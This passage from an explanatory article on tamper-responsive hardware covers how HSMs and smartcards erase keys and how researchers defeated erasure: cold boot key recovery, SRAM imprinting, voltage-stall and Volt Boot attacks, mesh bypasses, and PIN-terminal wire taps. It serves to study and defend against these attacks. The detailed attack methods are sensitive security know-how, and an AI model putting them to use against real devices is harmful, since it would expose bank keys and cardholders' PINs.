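Ten thousand computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would try all of these in about six hours. With 25 wrong bits there are about 2.5 × 10^26, or 2^88, keys to try, and the same computers would need about 800,000 years. Skorobogatov gives more than a million years for an attacker with a hundred times as much computing power, but his figures imply about 8,000. He concluded that the memory must stay unpowered until at least a fifth of the bits are corrupt.

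A cell that has lost its charge still powers up as a 0 or a 1, and about half the time it matches the old bit. For a fifth of a 128-bit key, or about 25 bits, to be wrong, about 50 cells must have lost their state. A designer who requires only a fifth of the cells to fail would leave only about 13 wrong bits, which is the six-hour case.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't know which cells failed. This is doubtful because the decay is regular, and an attacker who still has the chip can study it to learn which cells fail first. If the attacker knew exactly which cells had failed, 50 failures would leave only 2^50 candidates instead of 2^88, and the ten thousand computers would finish in under two minutes. Skorobogatov's 2018 study used a stricter criterion, counting a key as lost once half the cells had failed. Even then, the same knowledge would leave 2^64 candidates, which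 the computers could search in about three weeks. Real attackers would know less, so these figures are their best case, but they are a reason to wait until the data has almost completely disappeared before calling it erased.

### DRAM and the cold boot attack

Manufacturers set the interval between refreshes of a computer's DRAM, usually milliseconds, so short that practically no cell loses its data before the next refresh. A typical cell can hold its data for much longer than that.

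In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues filled the memory of six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with random-looking data and measured the errors after a power cut. At normal operating temperatures, the memory that faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds. In the 1999 machine, 41% of the bits were wrong after a minute, where 50% would mean complete loss. Newer memory generally faded sooner.

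They then chilled the memory of four of the machines to about −50 °C with an ordinary canned coolant. All four kept at least 99.8% of their bits for more than a minute without power, and in one machine fewer than one bit in a million was wrong after ten minutes. In the most extreme test, they took a module out of the 1999 machine and left it in liquid nitrogen for an hour. When they put it back, 0.17% of its bits had changed.

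A cold boot attack reads secrets from memory after a power cut, often with the help of cooling. Halderman and colleagues used this attack to defeat the disk encryption products BitLocker, FileVault and TrueCrypt, which all kept their keys in DRAM while the disk was in use. Someone who stole a locked or sleeping laptop could therefore read its encrypted disk.

Their most troubling finding for designers is that an attacker can correct errors in a key recovered from memory. A simple search that tried the most likely corrections first took 20 minutes to repair a key for AES, the standard modern cipher, with seven wrong bits, and would have taken ten days with 11. But to save time, encryption programs usually also keep a *key schedule* in memory, a longer set of values calculated from the key. The schedule for a 128-bit AES key contains 11 round keys of 128 bits each. All 1,408 bits follow from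 the original 128, and this redundancy works like an error-correcting code.

The key schedule of the older cipher DES has 16 subkeys, and each bit of the key appears in about 14 of them, so an attacker can compare the copies to find each bit's most likely original value. This would recover the whole key with a probability of over 98%, even if half of the bits that could decay had done so.

AES mixes the bits more thoroughly, but a program can also recover its key in pieces. Certain groups of seven bytes in the first two round keys depend on only four bytes of the original key. For each group, the program can rank the possible values of those four bytes by how well they fit the decayed data. It can then combine the best candidates from all the groups and check them against the full key schedule. The researchers' program recovered keys with 15% decay in a fraction of a second, and about half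 of the keys with 30% decay within 30 seconds.

DRAM decays in a known direction, which helps the attacker. Each cell's wiring determines whether it fades to 0 or to 1, and in these tests fewer than 0.1% of bits flipped the other way. A bit that still has its charged value is therefore almost certainly correct. SRAM has no common direction because each cell settles to whichever value its own transistors favour. Mahmod and Hicks point out that this makes the same correction methods harder to use on SRAM.

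The working copies of keys in an HSM's DRAM are exposed to the same attack. If the device responds to tampering only by stopping its processor and letting the DRAM lose its contents, those copies may outlast the original by seconds, and the key schedules stored beside them will help the attacker correct decayed bits. The protection then depends on how long the attacker takes to reach the DRAM chips after the first alarm.

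Computer makers and researchers responded to cold boot attacks in several ways. According to Mahmod and Hicks, Intel processors since the sixth generation have scrambled the data they send to DRAM, and researchers built systems that kept keys inside the processor instead of in DRAM. Phones and other small devices also have memory soldered to the circuit board, so an attacker can't quickly move it to another machine. An attack called FROST got around this by restarting the phone with different software while its DRAM still held its contents.

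Memory chips can be removed from a running device even when they are soldered in place. *Ice Ice Baby*, a 2023 REcon talk by two engineers from Red Balloon Security, presented a robot that does this while keeping the chips at −50 °C. It handles three older generations of DRAM, DDR1 to DDR3. Many devices spread each word of data over several chips, so the robot has to remove all of them at the same moment to get a consistent copy. The engineers built it from ordinary parts for less than $1,000, which puts the method within reach of IBM's "clever outsiders". The talk's description gives no error rates, so the method is hard to compare with the 2008 measurements.

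### Imprinting

Remanence ends when the charge is gone. An imprint can reveal a bit long after that.

*Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) describes a bank's security module from the late 1980s. Its lid switches cut the power as intended, but the SRAM had stored the same master keys for years, and when somebody switched the module on again, the keys reappeared with only about 5% to 10% of their bits wrong. Since a cell without an imprint would still power up with the right bit about half the time, between 80% and 90% of the cells must have carried a lasting imprint.

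The format of the keys made the remaining errors easy to fix. DES stores a key in bytes of seven key bits and one parity bit, which guards against accidental corruption by revealing whether a single bit in the byte has changed. Anderson and Kuhn considered a pair of keys with ten wrong bits between them. Without the parity bits, finding the errors would take roughly 2^50 DES operations. A parity failure identifies the damaged byte, leaving only seven possibilities for each error. This cuts the work by a factor of about a million, to roughly 2^30 operations. Even if one byte contained two errors, 2^40 operations would be enough.

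The effect is harder to see in later chips. Gutmann (2001), in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices*, explains that holding or repeatedly handling the same value puts uneven stress on a cell's transistors. In one set of SRAM tests, the cells' electrical properties shifted measurably after only 100 to 500 seconds. A shift of that size doesn't make the old key reappear at power-up, but an attacker with laboratory instruments might detect it. Gutmann therefore recommends that a cell hold the same bit of a key for no more than a few minutes, and sketches a program that inverts the key once a minute. The IBM 4758 uses periodic inversion for the same purpose.

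Imprints fade once the stress stops, and they fade faster in heat. The read times of the stressed SRAM returned to normal after about an hour and a half at 75 °C, three days at 50 °C, nearly two months at 20 °C, and three years at 0 °C. An attacker who keeps a stolen chip cold can preserve old imprints as well as the charge left when the power was cut.

Gutmann also describes a problem outside the memory cells. A chip that uses one private key all day sends the same signals along the same wires, perhaps trillions of times. The current gradually moves metal atoms in the wires, and this wear could reveal which values passed through most often. He knew of no quick way to remove these traces short of destroying the chip chemically.

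Recent experiments show that imprinting still affects SRAM on sale today. In *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026) stored a picture in two memory chips and aged the chips at 100 °C. Earlier methods of reading such an imprint needed a record of how the chip powered up when new, which an attacker would seldom have. Tisha and colleagues did without this record by ageing all the cells evenly for another 12 hours, after which the chips' power-up pattern was close to the original. They then compared the patterns from before and after this treatment to find which cells the picture had affected.

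The researchers recovered 21% of the data from one segment of memory, and 99% by combining 32 segments that had stored the same picture. The second figure matters for software, since thousands of devices may contain identical copies. It matters much less for keys in a well-designed HSM, because each device generates its own. The researchers estimate that an attacker with a single chip would still have to guess about 100 bits of a 128-bit key, which is far too many.

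Sources disagree about the direction of the imprint. Tisha and colleagues write that ageing biases a cell towards the value it stored. Stephen Vellankanni's master's thesis, *Aging-Induced Data Imprinting in SRAM Arrays* (2026), found that chips from several manufacturers became biased towards the opposite value. The thesis's result fits the mechanism that both works propose. The transistor that holds up the high side of the cell ages, so that side should rise more slowly at the next power-up and tend to end up low. The old bank module was clearly biased towards the values it had stored, so its chips may have aged through a different process. The direction matters little to an attacker, who can easily invert a whole key.

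Stephen Vellankanni also found that the imprints could remain visible for months at room temperature, and that a strong dose of radiation almost completely removed them from most of the aged chips. Radiation can therefore create or clear imprints, but using it to clear them is better suited to disposing of old equipment than to responding to an emergency inside a working device.

### What stays behind in erased flash

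A device must remove the trapped charge to erase flash or EEPROM, but *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* (Skorobogatov, 2005) showed that a normal erase leaves some of it behind.

His main example was the PIC16F84A, a common microcontroller. After an erase, its memory reads as blank, but cells that once held charge still differ very slightly from the others. This difference is smaller than the natural variation between cells, so he compared each cell with itself before and after one more erase. Only cells that had held data changed. He could still detect a difference in the chip's flash memory after 100 erase cycles, but the traces in its EEPROM were almost gone after ten.

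Charging every cell before erasing them all was a simple remedy, because he could then no longer tell which ones had held data. The attack also fails on many microcontrollers because they regulate the voltage of their memory internally or reset the memory circuits in a way that prevents the measurement. On a newer chip, the Atmel ATmega8, he recovered data only if the erase lasted less than 100 microseconds, and the standard erase takes 100 times as long.

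A device under attack may not have enough time or power for the remedy or a full-length erase, so it is still safer to encrypt secrets before storing them in flash, as the IBM 4758 did.

### Driving the supply below zero

Designers have mostly accepted remanence in the chips they buy and worked around it, using temperature sensors to catch an attacker who chills the memory and packaging that takes time to open. Some manufacturers offered SRAM with an extra circuit for destroying the data. One secure microcontroller, the DS5250, could wipe its memory within microseconds of a signal on either of two inputs, but few chips had this feature. In his 2018 paper, Skorobogatov proposed a cheaper method that works on ordinary SRAM.

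A crowbar brings the supply voltage down to zero, while Skorobogatov's circuit takes it briefly below zero. Every inverter in an SRAM cell contains a diode, a one-way path for current that arises as a by-product of manufacturing, leading from the inverter's output to the supply line. A silicon diode needs roughly 0.6 volts across it before it conducts well, which is presumably why grounding the supply leaves some charge behind to leak away slowly. When the supply goes negative, the diode conducts and the rest of the charge drains at once.

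A negative pulse of 5 microseconds left the SRAM of every microcontroller he tested in a random state. The Texas Instruments model normally kept its data for 8 milliseconds at room temperature, so the pulse erased it more than a thousand times faster. The pulse worked just as well in the cold, where it cut the remanence time from several minutes to a few microseconds. Chilling slows the leakage of charge through switched-off transistors, but with the pulse the charge no longer has to leave that way.

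The method removes charge but would not undo an imprint, so the device still has to invert its keys regularly. Skorobogatov tested microcontrollers from the 1990s and 2000s, and denser chips may respond differently. On flash and EEPROM, a similar pulse just before an erase left the data intact, but the fuses that blocked outside access cleared normally, which unlocked the chip. A designer would need to keep the pulse away from any flash or EEPROM on the same chip.

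A remanence time of a few microseconds is too short for anyone to realistically open a package and restore power before the key is gone. But while a crowbar circuit only has to make a connection, the pulse needs a circuit that can produce a negative voltage and stay intact for 5 microseconds. A shaped charge might destroy that circuit sooner.

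## How can an attacker stop the erasure from happening?

After a device detects an intrusion, it needs energy, a little time and a working circuit to erase its keys. Attackers have found ways to interfere with all three. In several of these attacks, the device detects the intrusion as intended, but the key survives.

### Withholding the programming voltage

The cheapest attack was to put sticky tape over one contact of an early smartcard. A smartcard has no battery and draws its power from the reader. Early cards kept their keys and counters in EEPROM, and changing that memory required a high "programming voltage", which the reader supplied through a separate contact. With that contact covered, the card could still calculate but could no longer change its stored data.

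Anderson and Kuhn describe how pay-TV viewers exploited this. Broadcasters issued cards with every channel enabled, then sent signals that switched off the channels a subscriber had not paid for. A card with a covered contact received these signals but could not record them, so its owner could cancel the subscription and keep watching. The same fault sometimes occurred by accident in public telephones, where a dirty or bent contact could stop the phone from deducting units from anyone's card.

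The attack is more serious against a PIN. A card normally counts wrong guesses and locks after a few. If it can't record a wrong guess, a thief can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs, which would take less than three hours at one guess a second.

Manufacturers responded by generating the programming voltage on the chip. An oscillator and a network of diodes and capacitors raised the ordinary 5-volt supply to 12 volts, so there was no longer a contact for an attacker to cover. This made the attack more expensive but still possible, because the capacitors are large enough to find under a microscope and an attacker can destroy them with a laser, ultrasound or a focused ion beam. Anderson and Kuhn point out that the attacker can then examine the chip with no risk of erasing it.

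Programmers had another remedy that needed no new hardware. The obvious program asks for the PIN, compares it with the stored one and deducts a try if it is wrong. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* recommends a different order:

1. Deduct a try from the counter.
2. Check the counter.
3. Ask for the PIN and compare it with the stored one.
4. If the PIN is right, give the try back.

If the card can't write to its memory, the check in step 2 can detect this before the thief makes a guess, and the card can refuse to continue. Blocking the write therefore no longer gives the thief unlimited guesses. This works as long as the thief can't restore an earlier copy of the card's memory.

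### Lowering the voltage until the eraser stalls

A chip's memory can keep its data at a lower voltage than its logic needs to work. An attacker can therefore lower the supply voltage until the circuits that would erase a key stop working but the key remains in memory.

*Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on two AMD field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures. The attack targeted registers, the small memory cells that hold the values a circuit is using, including keys in use. The chips normally run at 1 volt. At roughly 0.55 to 0.64 volts, depending on the chip and its clock speed, the transistors stopped switching and the clock stopped, but the registers kept their contents.

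Earlier researchers had fitted such chips with sensors that detect a stopped clock and overwrite the sensitive registers with random values. The overwriting worked when Mitard and colleagues stopped the clock at normal voltage. But when they stopped it by dropping the voltage, the registers kept their old values, even though two different sensors still detected the halt. A register accepts a new value only on a clock edge, when the clock signal changes, and the logic that should have delivered that edge no longer worked.

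Whether the chip's voltage alarm went off also depended on how fast the voltage fell. It went off when the researchers took about 400 microseconds to lower the supply voltage, but not when they lowered it within 80 microseconds. The alarm relies on digital readings, and the chip had stalled before a low reading came through.

The attacker can then take as long as needed to read the stalled chip. In one method, a laser shines through the back of the silicon, and the reflection shows which transistors are on. Scanning one register cell took about 35 minutes, so scanning the cells of a 128-bit key one by one would take a little over three days. The researchers also sent high-frequency signals into the power supply and measured the reflections, which depend slightly on the stored data. After 20,000 practice measurements with known keys, they recovered the first byte of an AES key, even though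 the chip had split each bit into three random-looking shares.

Mitard and colleagues concluded that a chip needs a response that doesn't depend on the clock. Designers then proposed sensors that reset the registers directly. Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) bypassed one of these sensors in *Chypothermia*.

The researchers built the sensor into OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, running on an AMD FPGA. The sensor passes the clock signal through a chain of delay elements. While the clock runs, different points along the chain have different values. When the clock stops, the last change travels to the end of the chain, all the values become equal, and the sensor triggers the reset. At room temperature, this happened fast enough to erase the AES key when the voltage suddenly dropped. They then put the board in a chamber at −36 °C, just above the −40 °C threshold of its temperature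 alarm, and repeated the voltage drop. This time the key survived, and they read it out after restoring the voltage.

The cold had slowed the delay chain, because transistors in many modern chips switch more slowly as they cool. The voltage therefore fell too far before the sensor could respond. The cold only delayed the erasure mechanism. It didn't preserve the data, as it does in a cold boot attack, because the data was not at risk of fading.

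As a remedy, Dana and colleagues tested a heater made of 1,500 small oscillating circuits around the sensor. It warmed the chip from −29 °C to −22.5 °C, and the erasure worked again. But with the heater on, the chip's core drew about 323 milliwatts instead of 30. At that rate, a 3-volt, 100-milliamp-hour battery would last less than an hour, so the heater would not suit an HSM that has to protect itself while unplugged.

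An HSM has an easier defense. A card meant for a server room can erase its keys at a much milder temperature than −40 °C, the alarm threshold the researchers chose because some equipment has to work in the Arctic. Both attacks also require access to the chip's power supply, and for the fast voltage drop in the cold, the researchers had removed about 99% of the capacitance that normally steadies the voltage. In an HSM, all of this is behind the sensor mesh. The results matter most for chips without such an enclosure, and for designers who might otherwise rely on a chip's own sensors if an attacker gets through the mesh.

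### Keeping the memory powered

Many devices depend on a power cut to clear their memory. The Volt Boot attack defeats this by supplying the power from somewhere else.

A modern processor chip has several power domains, groups of circuits that each have their own supply, so it can save energy by slowing down or switching off one part without affecting the others. The supply pins of each domain connect to capacitors and test points on the circuit board, where an attacker can attach an outside supply. Mahmod and Hicks used an outside supply to hold the domain containing the target memory at its normal voltage while they disconnected the device's main power. They then restarted the device with their own software and read the memory.

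Volt Boot doesn't need cold because the memory never loses power, so its data doesn't decay. Chilling had failed completely on the caches of a Raspberry Pi 4. Volt Boot also produces none of the scattered errors that make keys from a cold boot attack hard to reconstruct, and it doesn't depend on how leaky the transistors are. Once the rest of the Raspberry Pi was off, the memory drew only about 8 milliamps and could hold its data indefinitely.

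Mahmod and Hicks tested three chips:

- **Broadcom BCM2711**, from the Raspberry Pi 4. They recovered the contents of the first-level caches with 100% accuracy, and the processor's vector registers, which some encryption programs use to keep keys out of DRAM, also survived intact.
- **Broadcom BCM2837**, from the Raspberry Pi 3. The results were the same.
- **NXP i.MX535**, a multimedia processor. They recovered a test image from its 128 kilobytes of general-purpose on-chip memory with an error of 2.7%.

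The 100% figure applies to simple test programs running without an operating system. Under Linux on the Raspberry Pi 4, the researchers recovered everything from a 4-kilobyte block of test data. When the data was as large as the 32-kilobyte cache, they recovered about 90%, because other programs had already pushed some of it out. The errors on the NXP chip arose because its start-up code uses part of the memory as working space. On both Broadcom chips, start-up also overwrote the larger second-level cache, so the researchers could recover nothing from it. In all these cases, the missing data had been overwritten and had not faded.

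An encryption key is far smaller than 4 kilobytes, so the Linux result is little reassurance for anyone who keeps keys in a cache. Mahmod and Hicks considered five countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Effect on the attack | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put the whole chip on one supply | The memory can't stay on while the rest restarts | Worse performance and energy use, which makes it impractical |
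| Erase the memory when shutting down | Protects only an orderly shutdown | A sudden power cut stops the processor before it can erase anything |
| Erase the memory in hardware at every start | Removes the data before new software can read it | Large memories take longer to start, and existing chips lack the circuitry |
| Mark the memory as secure with TrustZone, ARM's isolation system | Ordinary software can't read it, and removing the mark erases it | Protects only memory that carries the mark |
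| Run only start-up software signed by the manufacturer | The attacker can't load a program to read the memory | Complicates updates, and some chips expose their memory through built-in start-up code |

Erasing at every start looks the most robust of these against Volt Boot, because the attacker has to restart the chip to read it. It would not help against the laser in Mitard and colleagues' experiment, which reads a chip without a restart.

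The IBM 4758's crowbar, which shorts the memory's power line to ground, is better than a simple power cut because an outside supply would have to overcome the short. But if the crowbar had a resistance of one ohm, holding the line at 3 volts would take 3 amps, which an ordinary laboratory supply can deliver. The crowbar therefore still depends on the mesh to keep an attacker from attaching a wire to the memory's side of the circuit.

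### Unlocking a chip that did not erase

Some erasures fail partway through, including on ordinary microcontrollers. These chips have security fuses, which are settings that stop outsiders from reading the chip's program and data. In many chips the fuses are cells of non-volatile memory, and the owner can reset them to reuse a locked chip. Manufacturers make the reset erase the whole chip as well, so that it doesn't expose the old contents. They say the chip erases the program and data well before it resets the fuses, so anyone who unlocks it should find it blank.

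Skorobogatov cleared SRAM with a power-supply pulse, but such a pulse could also prevent the erasure of flash and EEPROM in three older chip models, one from Microchip and two from Atmel. A large enough pulse just before a chip erase left each chip unlocked with its data intact.

The chip's control circuit stops the erase after a fixed time of about 20 milliseconds. If something has made the main memory harder to erase, the chip moves on to the fuses before the erase is finished. The manufacturers put the steps in the right order, but that order protects the data only if the first step succeeds, and the chip apparently does not check this before unlocking itself.

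A safer chip would read its memory back and clear the fuses only if the memory was blank. An attacker might try to disrupt that check too, but would then have to make both the erasure and the check fail in the right way. The program with the PIN counter also checks that the restrictive step has happened before it allows the permissive one.

Similar failures were already known in the 1990s. Anderson and Kuhn report that an unusual supply voltage could often clear the security bit of one Microchip microcontroller without erasing the rest of its memory. A short voltage drop sometimes did the same to the DS5000, a processor sold for security. Many devices had circuits to detect abnormal voltages, but designers had made them ignore very brief disturbances to avoid false alarms, and attackers used these brief disturbances.

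Skorobogatov's chips were old models too, so his results don't show how many current products have the flaw. He recommended that manufacturers test for it. Encrypting the stored data limits the damage, as it does in the IBM 4758.

### Destroying the eraser first

Weingart's shaped charge, whose jet crosses one centimetre in about 1.3 microseconds, is the most violent attack on the erasing circuit.

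Suppose the jet breaks the mesh one centimetre from the crowbar, which it then reaches in about 1.3 microseconds. With the component values used earlier, the crowbar takes about half a microsecond to drain the supply line, so the detection circuit has some 0.8 microseconds to register the break and close the switch. A fast circuit could do this, but one that waits a few microseconds to rule out electrical noise would be destroyed before it acted. Skorobogatov's negative voltage pulse, which clears SRAM, takes 5 microseconds. The jet travels nearly four centimetres in that time, and many small devices could not fit that much space between the mesh and the circuit.

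After the crowbar closes, the memory cells still take milliseconds or seconds to lose their charge, and they lose it faster while the line stays grounded. If the jet destroys the crowbar a microsecond after it closes, the line may be left unconnected, and the data will probably last longer than if the crowbar had survived. If the crowbar never closes and the memory still has power after the explosion, the attacker has no time limit. If the explosion cuts the memory's supply line, the attacker has to reconnect it before the data fades, which at room temperature only the most persistent SRAM chips might allow. The attacker could gain time by chilling the memory after the blast, when the temperature sensor may no longer be connected to anything that can respond.

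Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack publicly, and it would be hard to carry out. The jet has to destroy the erasing circuit but leave the memory chip, perhaps only centimetres away, readable. A designer can make this harder by placing the crowbar right beside the memory, so that a jet that destroys one is likely to destroy the other. Covered contacts and Volt Boot matter more in practice because people have shown that they work.

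### Making erasure the default

Railway engineers solved a similar problem with air brakes. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so they engage if a hose bursts, and nobody has to send a signal through the damaged hose.

A tamper-responsive device should erase its secrets by default when it loses power or control, without having to complete an action. EEPROM doesn't meet this requirement because it keeps its data unless the chip can apply a high voltage. A register doesn't meet it either if the chip needs a clock edge to overwrite it. Battery-backed SRAM comes closer because it loses its contents without power, but it loses them slowly and only if the voltage falls far enough.

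*Protection Against Physical Attacks Through Self-Destructive Polymorphic Latch*, by Cannon, Farheen and colleagues, describes a memory cell that follows the rule more closely. They argue that an attacker can disable a sensor or an eraser if it is separate from the memory, so they designed the cell to store data, detect tampering and erase the data itself.

The original cell design contains two NOR gates, logic circuits that each output a 1 only when both inputs are 0. Each gate's output feeds the other, and together they store one bit as a pair of opposite values. In the new cell, the gates become NAND gates, which output a 1 unless both inputs are 1, when the supply falls below a chosen level, about 0.8 volts in a circuit that normally runs at 1.1. When the clock signal is low, both NAND gates output a 1 whatever the cell held before, which erases the bit. An attacker could otherwise prevent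 this by stopping the clock high, so a companion circuit forces it low when the voltage drops.

The cell therefore loses its data at the voltages where Mitard and colleagues' registers kept theirs. In simulations the change took at most 4.7 nanoseconds, during which a shaped-charge jet would travel less than 0.05 millimetres.

Cannon and colleagues simulated 200 cells with random manufacturing variations. At half the normal voltage, 91% lost their data, and about a third of the rest flipped to the opposite value. For a 128-bit key, this would leave about 12 readable bits, some of them wrong. The attacker would still have to guess the other 116 bits, which is infeasible.

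The researchers call the overhead negligible, but by their own figures the cell takes up 2.6 times the area of an ordinary one, is roughly half as fast and uses about 28 times as much power on average when active. That may be acceptable for a few hundred key bits, but hardly for a large memory. They had not yet built the cell and had simulated its erasure only between 0 °C and 84 °C. Given what Dana and colleagues achieved at −36 °C, somebody should test it in the cold before relying on it.

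The cell also does not protect against Volt Boot, because an attacker who keeps the supply at its normal level never triggers the change. The rule therefore has to cover loss of control as well as loss of power. One way to do this is with a crowbar switch that closes by itself unless a working detection circuit holds it open. Cutting power to the detection circuit or destroying it would then ground the memory, as long as the switch survived. A failed component in the detection circuit would also ground the memory, so the bank's key custodians would have to reload the keys after faults unrelated to an attack.

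## Can an attacker get in without setting off the alarm?

A switch that grounds the memory by default protects a key when the power fails or a circuit breaks, but not when an attacker reaches the key while every circuit works and every sensor reads normal. Attackers have done this by working around the sensors, disabling them on an earlier visit, tapping a wire that no sensor covered, or sending the device commands that its own software accepted.

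### Working around the mesh

Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* explains that an attacker can bypass a wire sensor by wearing away the epoxy around it, for instance by sandblasting. In 2018 Skorobogatov showed that similar work is possible on a live circuit. His target was the Vasco Digipass 270, a battery-powered pocket device that generates one-time passwords for bank customers. He etched away the packaging with acid, masking the parts that had to survive, and exposed the chip with its battery still connected. Anderson concludes that decent laboratory technique is enough to attack live circuits protected by wires in epoxy.

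A bypass changes the resistance of the mesh, but the change can be tiny. *Can’t Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) gives the example of a mesh 10 centimetres square. An attacker who shorts out a patch 5 millimetres square, enough room for a handful of fine probes, changes the resistance by about 0.25%. A temperature change of less than one degree would change the resistance of a copper mesh by the same amount, because copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% per degree.

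Many security chips have their own mesh, a shield of fine lines in the top layer of metal. A smartcard's shield works only while a reader powers the card, so an attacker can take the card out, cut and reroute the lines with a focused ion beam, and restore power once the circuit is complete again. Attackers can also probe a chip through the back of the silicon. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Helfmeier and colleagues, who got past chips' tamper detection this way.

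The maintenance engineer needs none of this equipment. After the Visa module's lid switches, manufacturers added photocells and tilt switches, but an engineer could also disable those on a visit before the attack. By about 2000, the better products kept the batteries and other serviceable parts outside a solid block that held the sensors, the processor and the keys. An engineer would then have to cut or drill into the block, which a guard was supposed to notice. Anderson doubts that a minimum-wage guard can tell which tools a specialist should be using on an unfamiliar machine.

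Some engineers could get a bank's master key without touching the sensors. Banks split the key into two or three parts and gave them to different managers, who were supposed to enter them separately after a repair. Managers often handed all the parts to the engineer to save themselves the trouble. In one case, a dishonest engineer had the managers type the keys into a laptop that served as the module's terminal and recorded every keystroke.

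### PIN terminals whose sensors worked

A shop's card terminal has to protect secrets outside a guarded room. For *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two terminals widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

The Ingenico had a respectable set of sensors. Opening the case released a switch, and removing the keypad panel broke four contacts. A conductive ring connected to the battery surrounded each contact, presumably to stop an attacker from injecting a conductive liquid to keep the circuit closed. One layer of the circuit board was a sensor mesh to detect drilling from behind, and the processing module had its own mesh and a coat of resin.

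The weak point was the wire between the customer's card and the processor, which carried the PIN and a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip, both unencrypted. A thief with both could make a magnetic-strip card and withdraw cash wherever machines still accepted one. The Ingenico had a compartment on its back for optional expansion cards. No sensor covered the compartment, and the designers had left holes a millimetre wide through the circuit board there. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through one of the holes and touched the wire. They repeated the attack for a BBC programme on a terminal from a London shop, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

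The Dione had no sensor against drilling from behind. A 0.8-millimetre hole and a 4-centimetre needle were enough to reach the same signal.

Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. Manufacturers could qualify in four ways, such as by showing that defeating the sensors would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that fitting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours. With some practice, the researchers could attach their tap in minutes.

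They found that the sensors mostly worked and protected the banks' own keys fairly well. An industry insider told them that the individual modules of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but nobody had explained to the designers how their module fitted into the whole. The core specifications of EMV, the chip-card standard, ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing. The researchers proposed a public document of a few pages that would list every secret and every boundary it crosses. Such a list would have given engineers a reason to keep holes away from the card's data line.

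Encrypting the PIN on its way to the card would have helped more than another sensor, but British banks had issued cheaper cards that didn't support encryption. Even cards that did support it were not always safe. Eight of the 15 cards that the group examined had no digital signature on their list of supported PIN checks, so a device on the wire could alter the list and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

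*SoK*, by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, concludes from more than fifty attacks on circuit boards that designers should first encrypt and authenticate the traffic between chips, then use tamper detection for whatever cryptography can't protect, such as push-buttons and analogue circuits. An attacker who taps an encrypted wire without setting off the sensors still gets nothing useful.

### Attacks through the software interface

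An HSM has to accept commands from outside, and a permitted command can do as much damage as drilling into it. Suppose a module never outputs a key in readable form but offers two services. It will encrypt one key under another, so that a bank can move the key to a second module, and it will decrypt ordinary data. A programmer asks for key B encrypted under key A, then submits the result as ordinary data to be decrypted with key A. The module outputs key B in readable form. Each command is reasonable by itself, and neither triggers a sensor.

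Anderson writes that most flaws of this kind in the IBM 4758's banking software came from having to stay compatible with older encryption devices, and that most other security modules were worse. Fixing known flaws did not keep the modules secure, because Visa periodically required new operations for new payment features, and a new operation could introduce a flaw into every module at once.

*Tamper Resistance* describes two attacks on other manufacturers' modules. Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch reverse-engineered the software of a key token for the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3. They found code that let them introduce a verification key without proving who they were, and then use it to authorise the export of live keys. In 2019 Campana and Bédrune attacked a Gemalto SafeNet module. They fed malformed input to an emulator, a program in the manufacturer's development kit that imitates the HSM, until they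 found a bug that let data overflow its allotted memory. The same bug worked on a real module and let them install their own permanent software, which could download all the secrets.

The second attack is worse than drilling in one respect, because an attacker can practise exploiting a software flaw on an emulator without risk and then use it on every device of the same type, while an intruder with a drill has only one attempt at the device that matters. Some manufacturers now keep a small, clean internal interface and put a separate layer of software between it and the commands that customers use. Specialist firms also sell firewalls for HSMs. Anderson observes that many banks buy expensive modules mainly to satisfy formal requirements, and rely on other access controls to keep attackers away from them.

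### Missed alarms and false alarms

More sensitive sensors would catch some of the physical attacks, but they would also react to harmless events. Vibration, power surges and radio interference can all trigger false alarms, and Anderson considers temperature the worst problem. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C, so a device that erases itself when frozen can't be shipped reliably by ordinary freight. His group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

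Military equipment, by contrast, must be rated from −55 °C to +155 °C, so a cold alarm must not go off at temperatures where many SRAM chips keep their data for a minute or more after a power cut. The designer then needs an erasure method that works in the cold, such as Skorobogatov's negative voltage pulse or a thermite charge.

Frequent measurement makes false alarms more likely. A sensor that takes ten readings a second takes about 315 million a year. If one reading in a million crosses the alarm threshold by chance, the device will erase its keys almost every day. The designer can raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through, or require two high readings in a row. If the readings were independent, the second rule would cause a false alarm only about once in 3,000 years. But a passing lorry disturbs many readings in a row, and waiting for the second reading adds a tenth of a second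 to the detection time.

A saboteur may want the alarm to go off. Anyone who can get close enough to use freezer spray on a module can make it erase its keys in seconds, without knowing how to steal them. Operators usually protect against this by keeping the same keys in several HSMs at different sites. This limits the damage from one erasure, whether accidental or deliberate, but it also gives a thief more devices to choose from.

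### Covers that contain the key

A physical unclonable function (PUF) measures random manufacturing variation, and a device can derive a key from that measurement whenever it needs one, instead of storing the key. If the device measures its own cover, damaging the cover destroys the key, even with the power off and no battery.

Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) studied two versions of such a cover in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*. One is an 18.5 by 9 centimetre envelope that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes with an insulating film between them. The electrodes are 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart. The capacitance is slightly different at each point where an upper electrode crosses a lower one. The device measures 128 differences between these capacitances rather than their absolute values, which depend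 too much on variations that affect the whole sheet.

The measurements are never quite the same twice, so the device can't simply use them as a key. At the factory it goes through a procedure known as enrolment:

1. A random number generator produces a secret.
2. The device adds redundancy to the secret with an error-correcting code. The result is a codeword, C.
3. It measures the cover and records which of a few intervals each value falls into. This is the response, X.
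4. It combines the two into helper data, W = C ⊕ X, where ⊕ means addition without carrying. It stores W and keeps neither the secret nor the response.

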